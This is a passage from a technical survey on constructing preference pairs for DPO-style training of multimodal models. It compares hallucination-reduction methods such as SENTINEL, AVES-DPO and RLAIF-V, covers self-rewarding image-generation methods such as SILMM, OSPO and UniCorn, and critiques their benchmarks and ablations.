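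The benefit comes from the pairs. When the researchers trained the model on pairs of complete descriptions, one made of clean sentences and the other of hallucinated ones, 10.1% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 4.3% when they trained it on pairs of single sentences.

#### Results and ablations

Peng and colleagues made 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B from about 4,000 unlabelled images. Training on these pairs reduced the share of hallucinated descriptions from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER. Scores on general question-answering tests stayed level or rose slightly. The method also reduced the share on Object HalBench from 15.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model that wrote its own sentences for the pairs.

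The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B again:

| Version | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.3% |
| Objects count as invented when the detectors disagree | 8.3% |
| Objects count as real when the detectors disagree | 10.3% |
| Description continues from the model's usual sentence | 8.6% |
| Description continues from a hallucinated sentence | 14.3% |
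| Preferred sentence mentions only new objects | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 rewords both sentences | 4.8% |

The benchmark has only 300 descriptions, and half a percentage point is one or two of them, so the results for new objects and for GPT-4's wording are too close to the full method's to show a difference in hallucination. Peng and colleagues conclude that rewording harms training, but their evidence is mostly a 1.3-point drop on the general benchmark MM-Vet.

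The choice of verifier mattered much more. In another comparison, the share was 14.3% with Grounding DINO alone, 12.3% with YOLO World alone and 6.6% with both. A third detector, OmDet, often reported objects that weren't there, and training with it alone gave 19.3%. The number of pairs mattered too, since training on 2,000 pairs reduced the share only to 39.0%.

SENTINEL does not check attributes or relations. Its parser turns "a little black cat" into "cat, is, little" and "cat, is, black", but the script keeps only "cat". If the cat in the image is white, the sentence still counts as correct and may become the preferred output.

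### AVES-DPO: correcting the whole description

AVES-DPO, by Lim and colleagues, also checks attributes and relations, and it repairs the faulty description instead of looking for a better sample. A parser first converts the description into a scene graph, a list of its objects with their attributes and relations. The pipeline can check 148 kinds of object, 38 attributes and 17 relations. The attributes include 23 colours, three materials, four postures and eight states such as "open" and "wet", but no shapes.

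YOLO World and Grounding DINO check each object, and a label is accepted if they agree. If they disagree, the two much larger Qwen3-VL models check the image, and a label is accepted only if both give the same answer.

The pipeline checks attributes and relations only for objects that it has confirmed. It replaces a colour, for example, only if the two Qwen3-VL models agree that the colour is wrong and choose the same replacement from the list of colours.

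In the correction step, LLaVA-1.5 receives its own description with a list of the errors and their replacements, so it only has to edit the text.

Deleting errors tends to leave a short, plain description, so an enrichment step follows. LLaVA-1.5 processes the image again and adds visible details, with an instruction not to mention the objects that the verifiers rejected.

The new details may be wrong too, so the verifiers check the enriched description. If they find an error, LLaVA-1.5 tries again, up to three times for the 7-billion-parameter version and five for the 13-billion-parameter version. Descriptions that still fail are discarded.

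#### Results

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this produced 5,200 pairs. Training on them reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2% on Lim and colleagues' version of Object HalBench, and from 32.5% to 12.6% on AMBER. When Lim and colleagues tested SENTINEL's published model in the same way, they measured 12.6% on Object HalBench, only about two more descriptions in 500 than the 12.2% above. Peng and colleagues had reported 4.3% for SENTINEL using a different protocol.

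Both levels of object checking helped. The share was 16.6% with the detectors alone and 19.8% with the Qwen3-VL models alone. More data helped up to a point. The share was 38.6% with 600 pairs, 10.4% with 8,100 and 10.6% with 10,900. But the larger sets made the model mention fewer real objects, so Lim and colleagues settled on 5,200 pairs.

Correcting descriptions was less effective than training on the corrections. When LLaVA-1.5-7B corrected its own descriptions with the verifiers' help, 40.2% still contained an invented object by the benchmark's labels. The figure was 25.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version with the same verifiers, so the smaller model may simply be bad at making corrections. Rechecking is therefore important because it removes failed corrections from the training data.

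Some bad pairs remain. GPT-4o compared the two descriptions in 500 of the pairs and picked the rejected one as better in 11.3% of them. GPT-4o can also be wrong, but this suggests that roughly one label in nine may be reversed.

The pairs also contain much more information about objects than about anything else. The verifiers checked 19,610 objects, 2,562 attributes and 897 relations while building the pairs, or about one attribute for every two pairs and one relation for every six.

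### An attribute error from detection to finished pair

Suppose a photograph shows one green truck next to a wooden fence, and LLaVA-1.5-7B writes "A red truck is parked next to a fence." AVES-DPO would handle the error like this:

1. **Parse the sentence.** The scene graph has two objects (truck and fence), one attribute (the truck is red) and one relation (the truck is next to the fence).
2. **Check the objects.** Both detectors find the truck. Only one finds the fence, so the two Qwen3-VL models look for it, and both confirm it.
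3. **Check the colour.** Both Qwen3-VL models judge "red" to be wrong and pick "green" from the list. If one had picked "blue", the pipeline would have left out the correction.
4. **Check the relation.** Both models accept "next to".
5. **Correct the sentence.** LLaVA-1.5 receives the instruction to replace "red" with "green" and writes "A green truck is parked next to a fence."
6. **Add details.** LLaVA-1.5 writes "A green truck is parked next to a wooden fence. A dog sits beside it." The verifiers find no dog, so it has to try again.
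7. **Recheck.** The second attempt passes, and the pair is complete.

- **Preferred:** A green truck is parked next to a wooden fence. The truck has a rounded roof.
- **Rejected:** A red truck is parked next to a fence.

The word "rounded" passed the check because the list of attributes includes no shapes. If the roof is actually flat, the preferred answer contains a new error. The two answers also differ in length and detail, so the difference in colour provides only part of the training signal.

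LLaVA-1.5 wrote both answers, but the word "green" came from Qwen3-VL. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder may not have recorded the colour, in which case the pair can only train LLaVA-1.5 to say "green" more often.

Lim and colleagues excluded scenes with several objects of the same class, so the pipeline would have skipped this photograph if it had shown two trucks. This avoids confusion about which truck the text refers to, but it also removes many of the scenes where a model is most likely to give one object the colour of another.

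### RLAIF-V: asking about one claim at a time

Detectors can't check most attributes, so a more general verifier has to be another multimodal model or the model itself. Judging a long answer as a whole is hard for such models, so *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into easier parts.

The model being trained first answers the same request several times, with only the random seed changed, so the answers have a similar style. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns them into yes/no questions. "The clock reads around 11:20", for example, becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A multimodal model, the labeller, then answers every question. The score of an answer is

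$$S=-\,\big|\{\text{claims for which } p_{\text{no}}>p_{\text{yes}}\}\big|,$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the labeller's probabilities for "yes" and "no". An answer with one rejected claim scores −1 and beats an answer with three, which scores −3. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per request. They also drop pairs with a very short preferred answer until the preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. This matters because a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

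When LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model, labelled answers that had been split, people agreed with 96.7% of its labels. They agreed with 66.7% when it judged whole answers, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These percentages would fit a sample of only 30 pairs, so they may be imprecise, but the training results also favour splitting. After training with splitting, 20.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucination, compared with 53.1% after training without it, which was about the same as before training.

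The full method repeats the sampling, labelling and training in several rounds, so that each round's pairs come from the current version of the model. This reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's share from 54.5% to 10.5%, below the 12.6% of the model that had labelled its answers. A verifier therefore only has to answer short questions about the trained model's descriptions well enough, even if its own descriptions are no more accurate.

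#### The model as its own labeller

Yu and colleagues also trained OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, on its own judgments. Its share of hallucinated descriptions on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. In the human check RLHF-V used, its share of answers with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, well below GPT-4V's. This is good evidence that a model can find some of its own errors. Sun and colleagues had noticed that a model's yes/no answers can contradict its description, and RLAIF-V uses such contradictions.

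But OmniLMM already made far fewer errors than LLaVA-1.5-7B. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected only 43.8% of the false suggestions about an object's state, such as its colour. Suppose it also accepts 80% of the true ones, and its answers are independent. It then has to label a pair in which one answer calls the truck green and the other calls it red:

- It accepts "green" and rejects "red" in 0.80 × 0.438, or 35%, of cases. The label is correct.
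- It rejects "green" and accepts "red" in 0.20 × 0.562, or 11%, of cases. The label is reversed.
- In the remaining 54%, the scores are equal and the pair is dropped.

About a quarter of the remaining pairs would have reversed labels. It is therefore worth measuring a model's accuracy on yes/no questions with known answers, separately for objects, colours and positions, before the model labels its own data.

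The trained model can also help choose among its own answers at inference time. It generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest average per-token log-ratio between its own probabilities and those of the model before training. With 16 answers, OmniLMM's share in the human check fell further, from 35.6% to 29.5%, but each reply requires about 16 times as much generation.

### CSR, SIMA and SENA: how much the model judges itself

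Calibrated Self-Rewarding, or CSR, replaces questions with a numerical score. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5 write several candidates for each sentence and scored each sentence $s$ with

$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s).$$

$R_T$ is the probability that LLaVA-1.5 assigns to the sentence, and $R_I$ is 100 times the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence. The constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a pair.

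The model's own probability is an unreliable measure of truth, since the language prior can make a false sentence very likely. Zhou and colleagues added a CLIP score for this reason, but the formula gives it much more influence than the name "self-rewarding" suggests. For instance, two descriptions of the same giraffe and zebras had CLIP scores of 30.6 and 35.7. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, this gap changes the total by about 2.5, whereas $R_T$ can change it by at most 0.5 because a probability can't exceed 1. Unless $\lambda$ is close to 0 or the scores are rescaled, the CLIP score determines nearly all the choices between answers.

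Since CLIP's summary vectors are such a poor guide to left and right, CSR can hardly teach a model to tell them apart.

After three rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO descriptions with an invented object fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. A simpler version, in which the model graded its own answers without CLIP, reached 24.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on CLIP. CLIP made a larger difference for the 13-billion-parameter version, which reached 28.0% with it and 37.0% without it. These figures don't include coverage, so it's unclear whether the self-graded model became more accurate or just named fewer objects.

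*Beyond Human Data* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem with CLIP. It tends to favour answers that mention several objects, even if the question is about only one. The paper also describes SIMA, a 2024 method by Wang, Chen and colleagues, which samples answers from the model but needs a dataset with reference answers to decide which is better.

SENA uses only unlabelled images, 6,000 in each of three rounds. The model writes a question about each image, checks whether the question can be answered from the image, and replaces it if not. It then answers the question, describes the image, and uses the description to improve the answer. In one example, "Giraffe" became "Giraffe and zebras in a forest". The improved answer is the preferred output. The rejected output is the model's answer when given a noisy version of the image, as in SeVa.

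SENA has no verifier, so a model that invents a zebra in its description may copy it into the preferred answer. SENA still lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 35.1% to 20.5%. After one round, a basic version without the question check, the improved answers or an extra loss that rewards the model's own image descriptions left the share at 34.4%. Adding only the improved answers lowered it to 31.4%, and adding all three lowered it to 25.2%. Self-correction therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

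### Who writes the answers and who judges them

In most of these methods, "self" means that the model being trained writes both answers, while something else decides which is better.

| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Judge | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-DPO | Model | Model | DETR | 35.0% → 14.7% |
| SENTINEL | Model | Model | Grounding DINO, YOLO World | 35.5% → 14.6% |
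| AVES-DPO | Model, with replacements from Qwen3-VL | Model | YOLO World, Grounding DINO, two Qwen3-VL models | 32.5% → 12.6% |
| RLAIF-V | Model | Model | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 35.1% → 16.0% |
| RLAIF-V, own labels | Model | Model | Model, after a language model splits the answers | Tested on OmniLMM |
| CSR | Model | Model | Model's probability and CLIP | 35.1% → 16.9% |
| CSR's version without CLIP | Model | Model | Model | Not reported |
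| SIMA | Model | Model | Reference answers | 35.1% → 26.1% |
| SENA | Model, improved by itself | Model, from a noisy image | None; the label follows from the construction | 35.1% → 20.5% |

Tan and colleagues tested RLAIF-V, CSR, SIMA and SENA on AMBER under the same conditions. They also tested SeVa and STIC, which corrupt the image or the prompt, and found no improvement (37.3% and 35.8%).

Lim and colleagues list the feedback for SENTINEL and AVES-DPO as "Self", although outside models label the pairs in both methods. They also list LLaVA-RLHF as "Self-Reward", but crowdworkers chose between its answers. Compagnoni and colleagues count only proprietary language models as external support, so DETR doesn't appear in their comparison. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) describes CSR as scoring its own answers with visual constraints, but doesn't mention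 that the constraints come from CLIP.

CSR is a borderline case. LLaVA-1.5 already contains CLIP's image encoder, but CSR has to add CLIP's text encoder to score sentences. By the strict definition, only SENA, RLAIF-V with its own labels, and CSR without CLIP use self-constructed preference data, and RLAIF-V still uses a language model to split the text.

On AMBER, the methods with detectors left hallucinations in 12.6% to 14.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, compared with 20.5% for SENA. This gap does not isolate the detectors' contribution, because the methods also differ in their images, number of pairs and losses, and SENA's model mentioned more of the real objects. A detector that only detects objects has no advantage for checking colours and shapes. The options for those are a larger multimodal model, as in AVES-DPO, or the model's own yes/no answers, if they are accurate enough.

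## Making pairs of generated images

Checking a model's description of a photograph requires knowing what the photograph shows, which is why many methods use detectors or larger models. Generated images are easier to check because the prompt defines a correct output. If the prompt asks for a blue house, the verifier only has to check whether the image shows one. A unified model can write the prompt, draw the image and answer questions about it, so it can make complete preference pairs without photographs, people or other models.

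This only works if the model judges images better than it draws them. *UniCorn* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in BAGEL, a unified model that generates images by diffusion. BAGEL did well on benchmarks for judging generated images but often drew scenes incorrectly, even when it could point out the errors.

### Pairing the best sample with the worst

An early method of this kind came from Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SILMM*. It has five steps:

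1. **Write prompts.** The model produces 16,000 prompts about attributes, layout (number and position), relations such as actions, and combinations of these.
2. **Draw images.** It draws 30 images for each prompt, using different random seeds.
3. **Write questions.** It splits the prompt into yes/no questions. "A blue house and a purple cat" could become "Is there a house?", "Is there a cat?", "Is the house blue?" and "Is the cat purple?".
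4. **Score the images.** It answers the questions about each image.
5. **Form pairs.** The highest-scoring image becomes the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

The score of an image $y$ with $K$ questions is

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(y),\qquad s_k(y)=p(\text{yes}\mid y,q_k)-p(\text{no}\mid y,q_k).$$

Each margin $s_k$ runs from −1 (a certain "no") to 1 (a certain "yes"). Unlike RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims, this score also reflects how confident the model is.

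On T2I-CompBench++, the attribute score rose from 0.19 to 0.40 for SEED-LLaMA, an older unified model, and from 0.45 to 0.60 for the stronger Emu3. The layout score improved much less, from 0.20 to 0.25 for SEED-LLaMA and from 0.32 to 0.36 for Emu3. Qu and colleagues suggest that the models rarely generated a correct layout, which left few good images to choose from, and that they had trouble judging layouts.

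The researchers then changed the scoring rule and trained a third model, DreamLLM. (DreamLLM normally produces the same visual features every time it receives a prompt, so they randomly switched off parts of the network to get different images. They also adapted DPO to work with continuous features.)

| Scoring rule | DreamLLM's attribute score after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.229 |
| Random scores | 0.234 |
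| Share of "yes" answers | 0.254 |
| Mean of p(yes) − p(no) | 0.349 |

Training with random scores hardly helped, so the gain came from the model's judgments rather than just from more training on its own images. The model's confidence in its answers also mattered a great deal, probably because counting "yes" answers produced many ties, which a small difference in probability can break.

Splitting the prompt was less important. When DreamLLM answered a single question, the whole prompt followed by a question mark, its attribute score still reached 0.337. Splitting mattered much more in RLAIF-V, probably because that method judges long descriptions, while these prompts are often a few words long.

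#### SUDER: scoring an image by how well it predicts the prompt

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, did without questions. Their method, SUDER, gives Janus-Pro-7B an image it has drawn and computes how likely the model would be to write the original prompt in response:

$$R(y)=\frac{1}{|x|}\log\pi_\theta(x\mid y),$$

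where $x$ is the prompt, $|x|$ is its length in tokens and $y$ is the image. If the cat in the image is blue, "purple" should get a low probability and reduce the score. The language prior affects the score too, since some colours are more usual for a house than others. But all the images in a comparison share the same prompt, so this should affect them in similar ways.

The score takes one pass through the model, so it needs less compute than writing and answering several questions. But it mixes informative words such as "purple" with words such as "a" and "and", and it doesn't show which requirement the image failed to meet.

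The model generates eight images per prompt, and the best and worst form a pair. Hong and colleagues trained on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. The model produces the images and labels itself, but the 5,600 prompts come from the training set of T2I-CompBench, the original version of the benchmark.

SUDER also trains the model to describe images, by reversing the calculation. A description gets a high score if it makes the tokens of the original image likely. Training Janus-Pro-7B on descriptions alone lowered its colour score for generated images from 0.64 to 0.53. Training on images alone raised the score from 0.64 to 0.78, and training on both gave nearly the same result.

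### When the best and worst images are equally good

The best and worst of several images can still be equally faithful to the prompt. Oh and colleagues followed SILMM's procedure with Janus-Pro-7B to make 16,000 pairs and found that a substantial share of them had this problem. They define two kinds of uninformative pair, counting a question as passed if its margin is above 0:

- In an **ambiguous pair**, both images pass and fail exactly the same questions.
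- In a **false pair**, both images pass every question, or both fail every question. All false pairs are therefore also ambiguous.

With the four questions about the house and the cat, this gives:

| Higher-scoring image | Lower-scoring image | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Blue house, purple cat | Blue house, blue cat | Informative |
| Blue house, blue cat | Blue house, green cat | Ambiguous |
| Blue house, purple cat | Blue house, purple cat | Ambiguous and false |
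| Empty field | Empty street | Ambiguous and false |

The name "false" is slightly misleading. Oh and colleagues also use it for pairs in which the better image is labeled as rejected, but their formal definition doesn't require this. If both images are correct, the label is arbitrary rather than reversed.

False pairs are most common when a prompt is very easy or very hard. Suppose a model draws "a green dress" correctly 98% of the time. If the images are independent, all 30 will be correct in about 55% of cases, so even the "worst" image will have nothing wrong with it. Likewise, if the model gets a prompt right only 2% of the time, all 30 images will be wrong in about 55% of cases. With eight images per prompt, all of them will be correct in 43% of cases even when the success rate is only 90%.

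However, some of these pairs may still be useful. Two images can both pass the question about the purple cat, but with margins of 0.9 and 0.1 because the second cat is greyish or partly hidden. This pair is ambiguous by the definition above, although the first image is clearly better. DreamLLM improved much more when the score included such differences in confidence, so treating these pairs as worthless probably overstates the problem. SILMM's pairs also improved Janus-Pro-7B substantially in Oh and colleagues' own tests, which suggests that the uninformative pairs mostly dilute the training signal.

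### OSPO: drawing the worse image on purpose

OSPO avoids relying on luck for the contrast. It draws the preferred image from the right prompt and the rejected image from a slightly wrong one, much as APASI writes an error into a description. One model does everything:

1. **Write base prompts.** The model writes 20,000 prompts in four categories: attributes (colour, shape and texture), layout (position and number), non-spatial relations such as actions, and complex scenes. Examples include "a green dress" and "a phone on the right side of a bag". The researchers regularly change the examples in the instructions to keep the prompts varied.
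2. **Edit each prompt.** The model writes three altered versions by replacing, swapping or dropping an object or attribute.
3. **Add detail to both prompts together.** The model expands the base prompt and an edited version into two longer prompts with the same setting. Oh and colleagues call this densification.
4. **Draw one image from each.** This gives three candidate pairs, or six images, per base prompt. The model's attention also provides a rough outline of the objects, which OSPO later uses to give them more weight in training.
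5. **Ask yes/no questions.** The model turns the base prompt into questions and answers them about both images in each pair.
6. **Filter and select.** A script discards unreliable pairs and keeps the one whose preferred image has the highest score. If no pair passes, it drops the prompt.

Oh and colleagues give these examples of the edits:

| Edit | "A blue house and a purple cat" | "A book above a dog" |
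|---|---|---|
| Replace | A green house and a yellow cat | A book under a dog |
| Swap | A purple house and a blue cat | A dog above a book |
| Drop | A blue house | A dog and a book |

Swapping colours produces the same binding error that image generators tend to make. Position edits are less distinct. "A book under a dog" and "a dog above a book" describe the same scene, and an image of "a dog and a book" may happen to show the book above the dog, so more position pairs need to be filtered out. Prompts with a single object, such as "a green dress", only get replacements, because there is nothing to swap.

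Densification gives the two images more in common. In the published example, it adds a porch, wooden steps and wildflowers to both prompts and puts the cat on the steps in each. Unlike an edited description and its original, the two images still differ in many details because the model generates them separately.

OSPO discards the long prompts before training and attaches the original short prompt to each pair of images, so the model learns to draw from "a blue house and a purple cat" what it previously drew from a detailed description. This can teach the model both to avoid the edited colours and to draw short prompts as carefully as long ones. STIC similarly takes its preferred descriptions from a more careful prompt.

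#### A worked example of the filter

The filter keeps a pair only if the preferred image has an average score of at least 0.6 and the rejected image fails at least one question. The following margins for the house and the cat are made up. The rejected image comes from the prompt with the colours swapped.

| Question | Preferred image | Rejected image |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a house? | 0.9 | 0.9 |
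| Is there a cat? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Is the house blue? | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Is the cat purple? | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The preferred image passes with an average of 0.70, although the margin for the cat is only 0.4, which means a 70% probability of "yes" if "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. The rejected image fails both colour questions, so the script keeps the pair. If the model had drawn a blue house and a purple cat despite the swapped prompt, the second image would have passed every question and the script would have discarded the pair.

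Together, the rules remove every false pair, at least by the model's own answers, but some ambiguous pairs can still pass. A preferred image with margins of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.2 has an average of 0.625, so it passes even though the model answers that the cat isn't purple. If the rejected image fails only the same question, the pair is ambiguous. Its label could also be reversed, because neither rule compares the two averages.

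This can't happen with two questions, since an image that fails one of them has an average of at most 0.5. In the instructions that Oh and colleagues gave the model, simple prompts have only two questions, such as "Is there a white harp?" and "Is there a rust soup?". The risk is therefore greatest for long, complex prompts.

The model's answers determine the label in SILMM, but in OSPO the label comes from the prompts and the answers can only remove a pair. Suppose the model detects blue and purple in the image but can't tell which object has which colour, so it answers "yes" to every question. SILMM might then prefer the wrong image, while OSPO would discard the pair because the rejected image seems to be correct. A verifier with this weakness mostly reduces the amount of training data OSPO has. OSPO's approach is particularly helpful for layout, the category in which Janus-Pro-7B's answers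 agreed least with those of a stronger model.

### Results on Janus-Pro-7B

Oh and colleagues compared the three methods on T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval:

| Janus-Pro-7B | Before | SILMM | SUDER | OSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T2I-CompBench++* | | | | |
| Colour | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Shape | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Texture | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 2D position | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
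| *GenEval* | | | | |
| Colour attribution | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Position | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Counting | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

On the first benchmark, OSPO greatly improved colour, shape and position and beat both other methods. On GenEval, it raised the overall score only from 0.80 to 0.83, and SUDER did slightly better. OSPO had a similar effect on the small version of the model, Janus-Pro-1B, raising its colour score from 0.35 to 0.83 but its overall GenEval score only from 0.73 to 0.76.

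#### Why the two benchmarks disagree

OSPO's base prompts follow the format of T2I-CompBench++, with the same categories and the same patterns, such as "a [colour] [object] and a [colour] [object]". The benchmark deliberately includes unusual combinations such as a white banana, and OSPO's instructions contain similar ones, such as a red elephant. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that T2I-CompBench++ is the only one of their benchmarks whose prompts overlap in distribution with the training data.

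Part of the gain may therefore come from training on this kind of prompt. The scoring is also similar, because OSPO selects its training images by question answering, much as BLIP scores attributes on the benchmark. This could favour images with large, clearly separated objects in strong colours, because questions about them are easy to answer. GenEval's detector and rules would reward such images less directly.

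GenEval also leaves less room for improvement, since Janus-Pro-7B already scored 0.98 for single objects. It is therefore fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score training closed. This was 70% for colours on T2I-CompBench++, but about 15% for colour attribution on GenEval, which tests a very similar skill. The lack of room doesn't explain this difference, and most of the colour gain on T2I-CompBench++ apparently didn't carry over to GenEval.

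Position looks better by this measure. OSPO closed about 23% of the gap to a perfect score on both benchmarks, going from 0.17 to 0.36 on one and from 0.78 to 0.83 on the other. The benchmarks check positions differently, so the close match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that the improvement is not specific to one set of prompts.

The overlap affects some comparisons more than others. SILMM uses the same prompt format as OSPO, and SUDER trained on prompts from the original benchmark, so all three had an advantage over models without such training. OSPO's colour score of 0.86 exceeds DALL-E 3's 0.78 and FLUX.1's 0.74, but this doesn't show that Janus-Pro-7B became better at colours than those generators in ordinary use.

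The baseline also varies between evaluations. Oh and colleagues measured a colour score of 0.52 for Janus-Pro-7B before training, while Hong and colleagues had reported 0.64 for the same model. SUDER's trained model was not publicly available, so the table combines its published scores with a baseline from a different evaluation. This makes SUDER's colour gain appear to be 26 points, although it was 14 points in Hong and colleagues' own tests. The same difference in evaluation could explain part of the eight-point gap between OSPO and SUDER.

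Oh and colleagues attribute SUDER's lead in counting to its use of image-text pairs from COCO, but according to the original SUDER paper, Hong and colleagues used COCO images without annotated pairs. The reason for the lead is unclear.

DPG-Bench, with its long prompts, gives a modest result too. SILMM raised Janus-Pro-7B's score from 83.8 to 84.6, and OSPO raised it to 85.6.

### Which data stages matter

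Oh and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro-7B on data from shortened versions of the pipeline. "Filtering" means discarding pairs that break the two rules, and "selection" means choosing the pair with the best preferred image.

| Added detail | Filtering | Selection | T2I-CompBench++ attributes | GenEval overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 0.418 | 0.796 |
| No | No | No | 0.618 | 0.816 |
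| No | Yes | No | 0.549 | 0.814 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.627 | 0.814 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.641 | 0.823 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.716 | 0.813 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.724 | 0.805 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.756 | 0.831 |

OSPO's edited prompts account for the largest part of its improvement in attributes. Even without added detail or any checks, they raised the score on three attributes from 0.418 to 0.618. SILMM's pairs, which the model had scored, gave an average of 0.584 on the same attributes. This comparison favours OSPO's way of making pairs, but OSPO also trains with a different loss.

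Adding detail raised the score by another 0.10, to 0.716. To check the images directly, the researchers had InternVL3.5-14B, a stronger vision-language model, answer the questions about them. Added detail made the preferred images more faithful to the base prompt in every category. It also slightly improved the rejected ones, perhaps because they contain most of the same objects.

Filtering and selection together contributed the last 0.04. These checks gave a gain of 0.040 when the prompts had added detail and 0.023 when they did not, although Oh and colleagues write that the checks matter more without the detail.

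Filtering alone even lowered the score from 0.618 to 0.549 when the prompts were short, possibly because fewer images generated from short prompts reach the threshold, so the filter removes much of the data and leaves mainly easy prompts. In another test, raising the threshold above 0.6 improved the benchmark scores slightly but also left fewer pairs for training.

On GenEval, all the trained versions scored between 0.805 and 0.831. Most of the differences are too small to rank the individual steps, although the full pipeline scored highest on both benchmarks.

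Scores rose steadily with the number of base prompts, and even a small set gave a clear improvement. Several candidate pairs per prompt worked better than one, but the benefit levelled off, so Oh and colleagues used three. Repeating the whole procedure with the trained model added little after the first round.

### A different model and human raters

The gains were smaller on UniTok-MLLM-8B, another unified model that generates images as tokens. Its attribute score rose from 0.646 to 0.677, its layout score stayed at 0.414, and its overall GenEval score rose from 0.59 to 0.62. Oh and colleagues note that this model is much weaker than Janus-Pro-7B at understanding images and reasoning, and that OSPO relies on both abilities to write the edits and check the pairs.

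That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. UniTok-MLLM-8B started with a much higher attribute score than Janus-Pro-7B, and it trained for 300 steps instead of 800, at a lower learning rate. Its GenEval gain was also about as large as Janus-Pro-7B's. The clearest sign that the pairs were less useful for this model is that it didn't improve in layout.

Features that people don't care about can raise automatic scores, so the researchers also asked 20 people to rate images for 27 prompts. For each prompt, they saw one image from the original Janus-Pro-7B, one from the version trained with SILMM and one from the version trained with OSPO. They rated every image from 1 to 5 on whether all the objects were there, whether the attributes and positions were right, and how natural and attractive it looked.

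OSPO did best on all three criteria, with the largest improvements in objects and attributes. This is evidence that people can see its gains and that the images didn't become uglier. But the study is small. All twenty people rated the same 27 images per model, so a few unusually good or bad images could change the averages even if the raters agreed closely. The comparison did not include SUDER.

### UniCorn: learning from corrections

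In January 2026, UniCorn applied the idea of a self-sufficient model to BAGEL. Han and colleagues had BAGEL write 5,000 prompts in ten categories, generate eight images per prompt, and score each image from 0 to 10. The model used separate criteria for each category and explained its reasoning before giving a score.

UniCorn uses the best and worst images differently from the other methods. It has no preference loss and instead fine-tunes the model on its best images, together with three other kinds of example:

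- **Captions:** the model sees its best image and has to write the prompt.
- **Judgments:** it sees a prompt and an image and has to produce the score with the reasons.
- **Corrections:** it sees the prompt, a worse image and the judgment, and has to draw the better image.

In the corrections, the worse image is part of the input, so the model learns how to improve it. With DPO or SimPO, the model would learn to make that image less likely. Ordinary fine-tuning also suits a diffusion model like BAGEL, because this kind of training doesn't need the probability of a whole image.

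Training took about seven hours on eight H800 GPUs. It raised BAGEL's GenEval score by 4 points and its DPG-Bench score to 86.8. These results are weak evidence of whether UniCorn's data are better than OSPO's, because the two methods start from different models.

UniCorn also returns to sampling several images from the same prompt, so the better and worse images can be almost equally good. The written judgment may help by identifying what is wrong with the worse image, but the model can't learn much from correcting a flawless one. Later work has continued to use self-generated feedback. For example, *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) rewards a unified model for consistency in both understanding and generating images.

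## Training on the pairs

The training program works through the preference pairs in small batches. For each pair, it computes the probability of both outputs under the model and, with DPO, under the frozen copy. It then changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. Most researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to each. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 64 means training about 520,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

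### What one update does

The gradient of the DPO loss determines how each pair changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\beta\cdot\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l)-\beta\rho(y_w)\big)\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- **The constant β** scales every update. It also determines how soon the next factor shrinks.
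- **The weight σ(…)** lies between 0 and 1 and shows how far the model still is from ranking the pair correctly. It is 0.5 before training. In the earlier example with the blue car, where the log-ratios reached 2 and −3, it falls to 0.38 with β at 0.1 and to 0.08 with β at 0.5.
- **The difference between the two gradients** is the direction of the update. It makes the preferred output more probable and the rejected one less probable.

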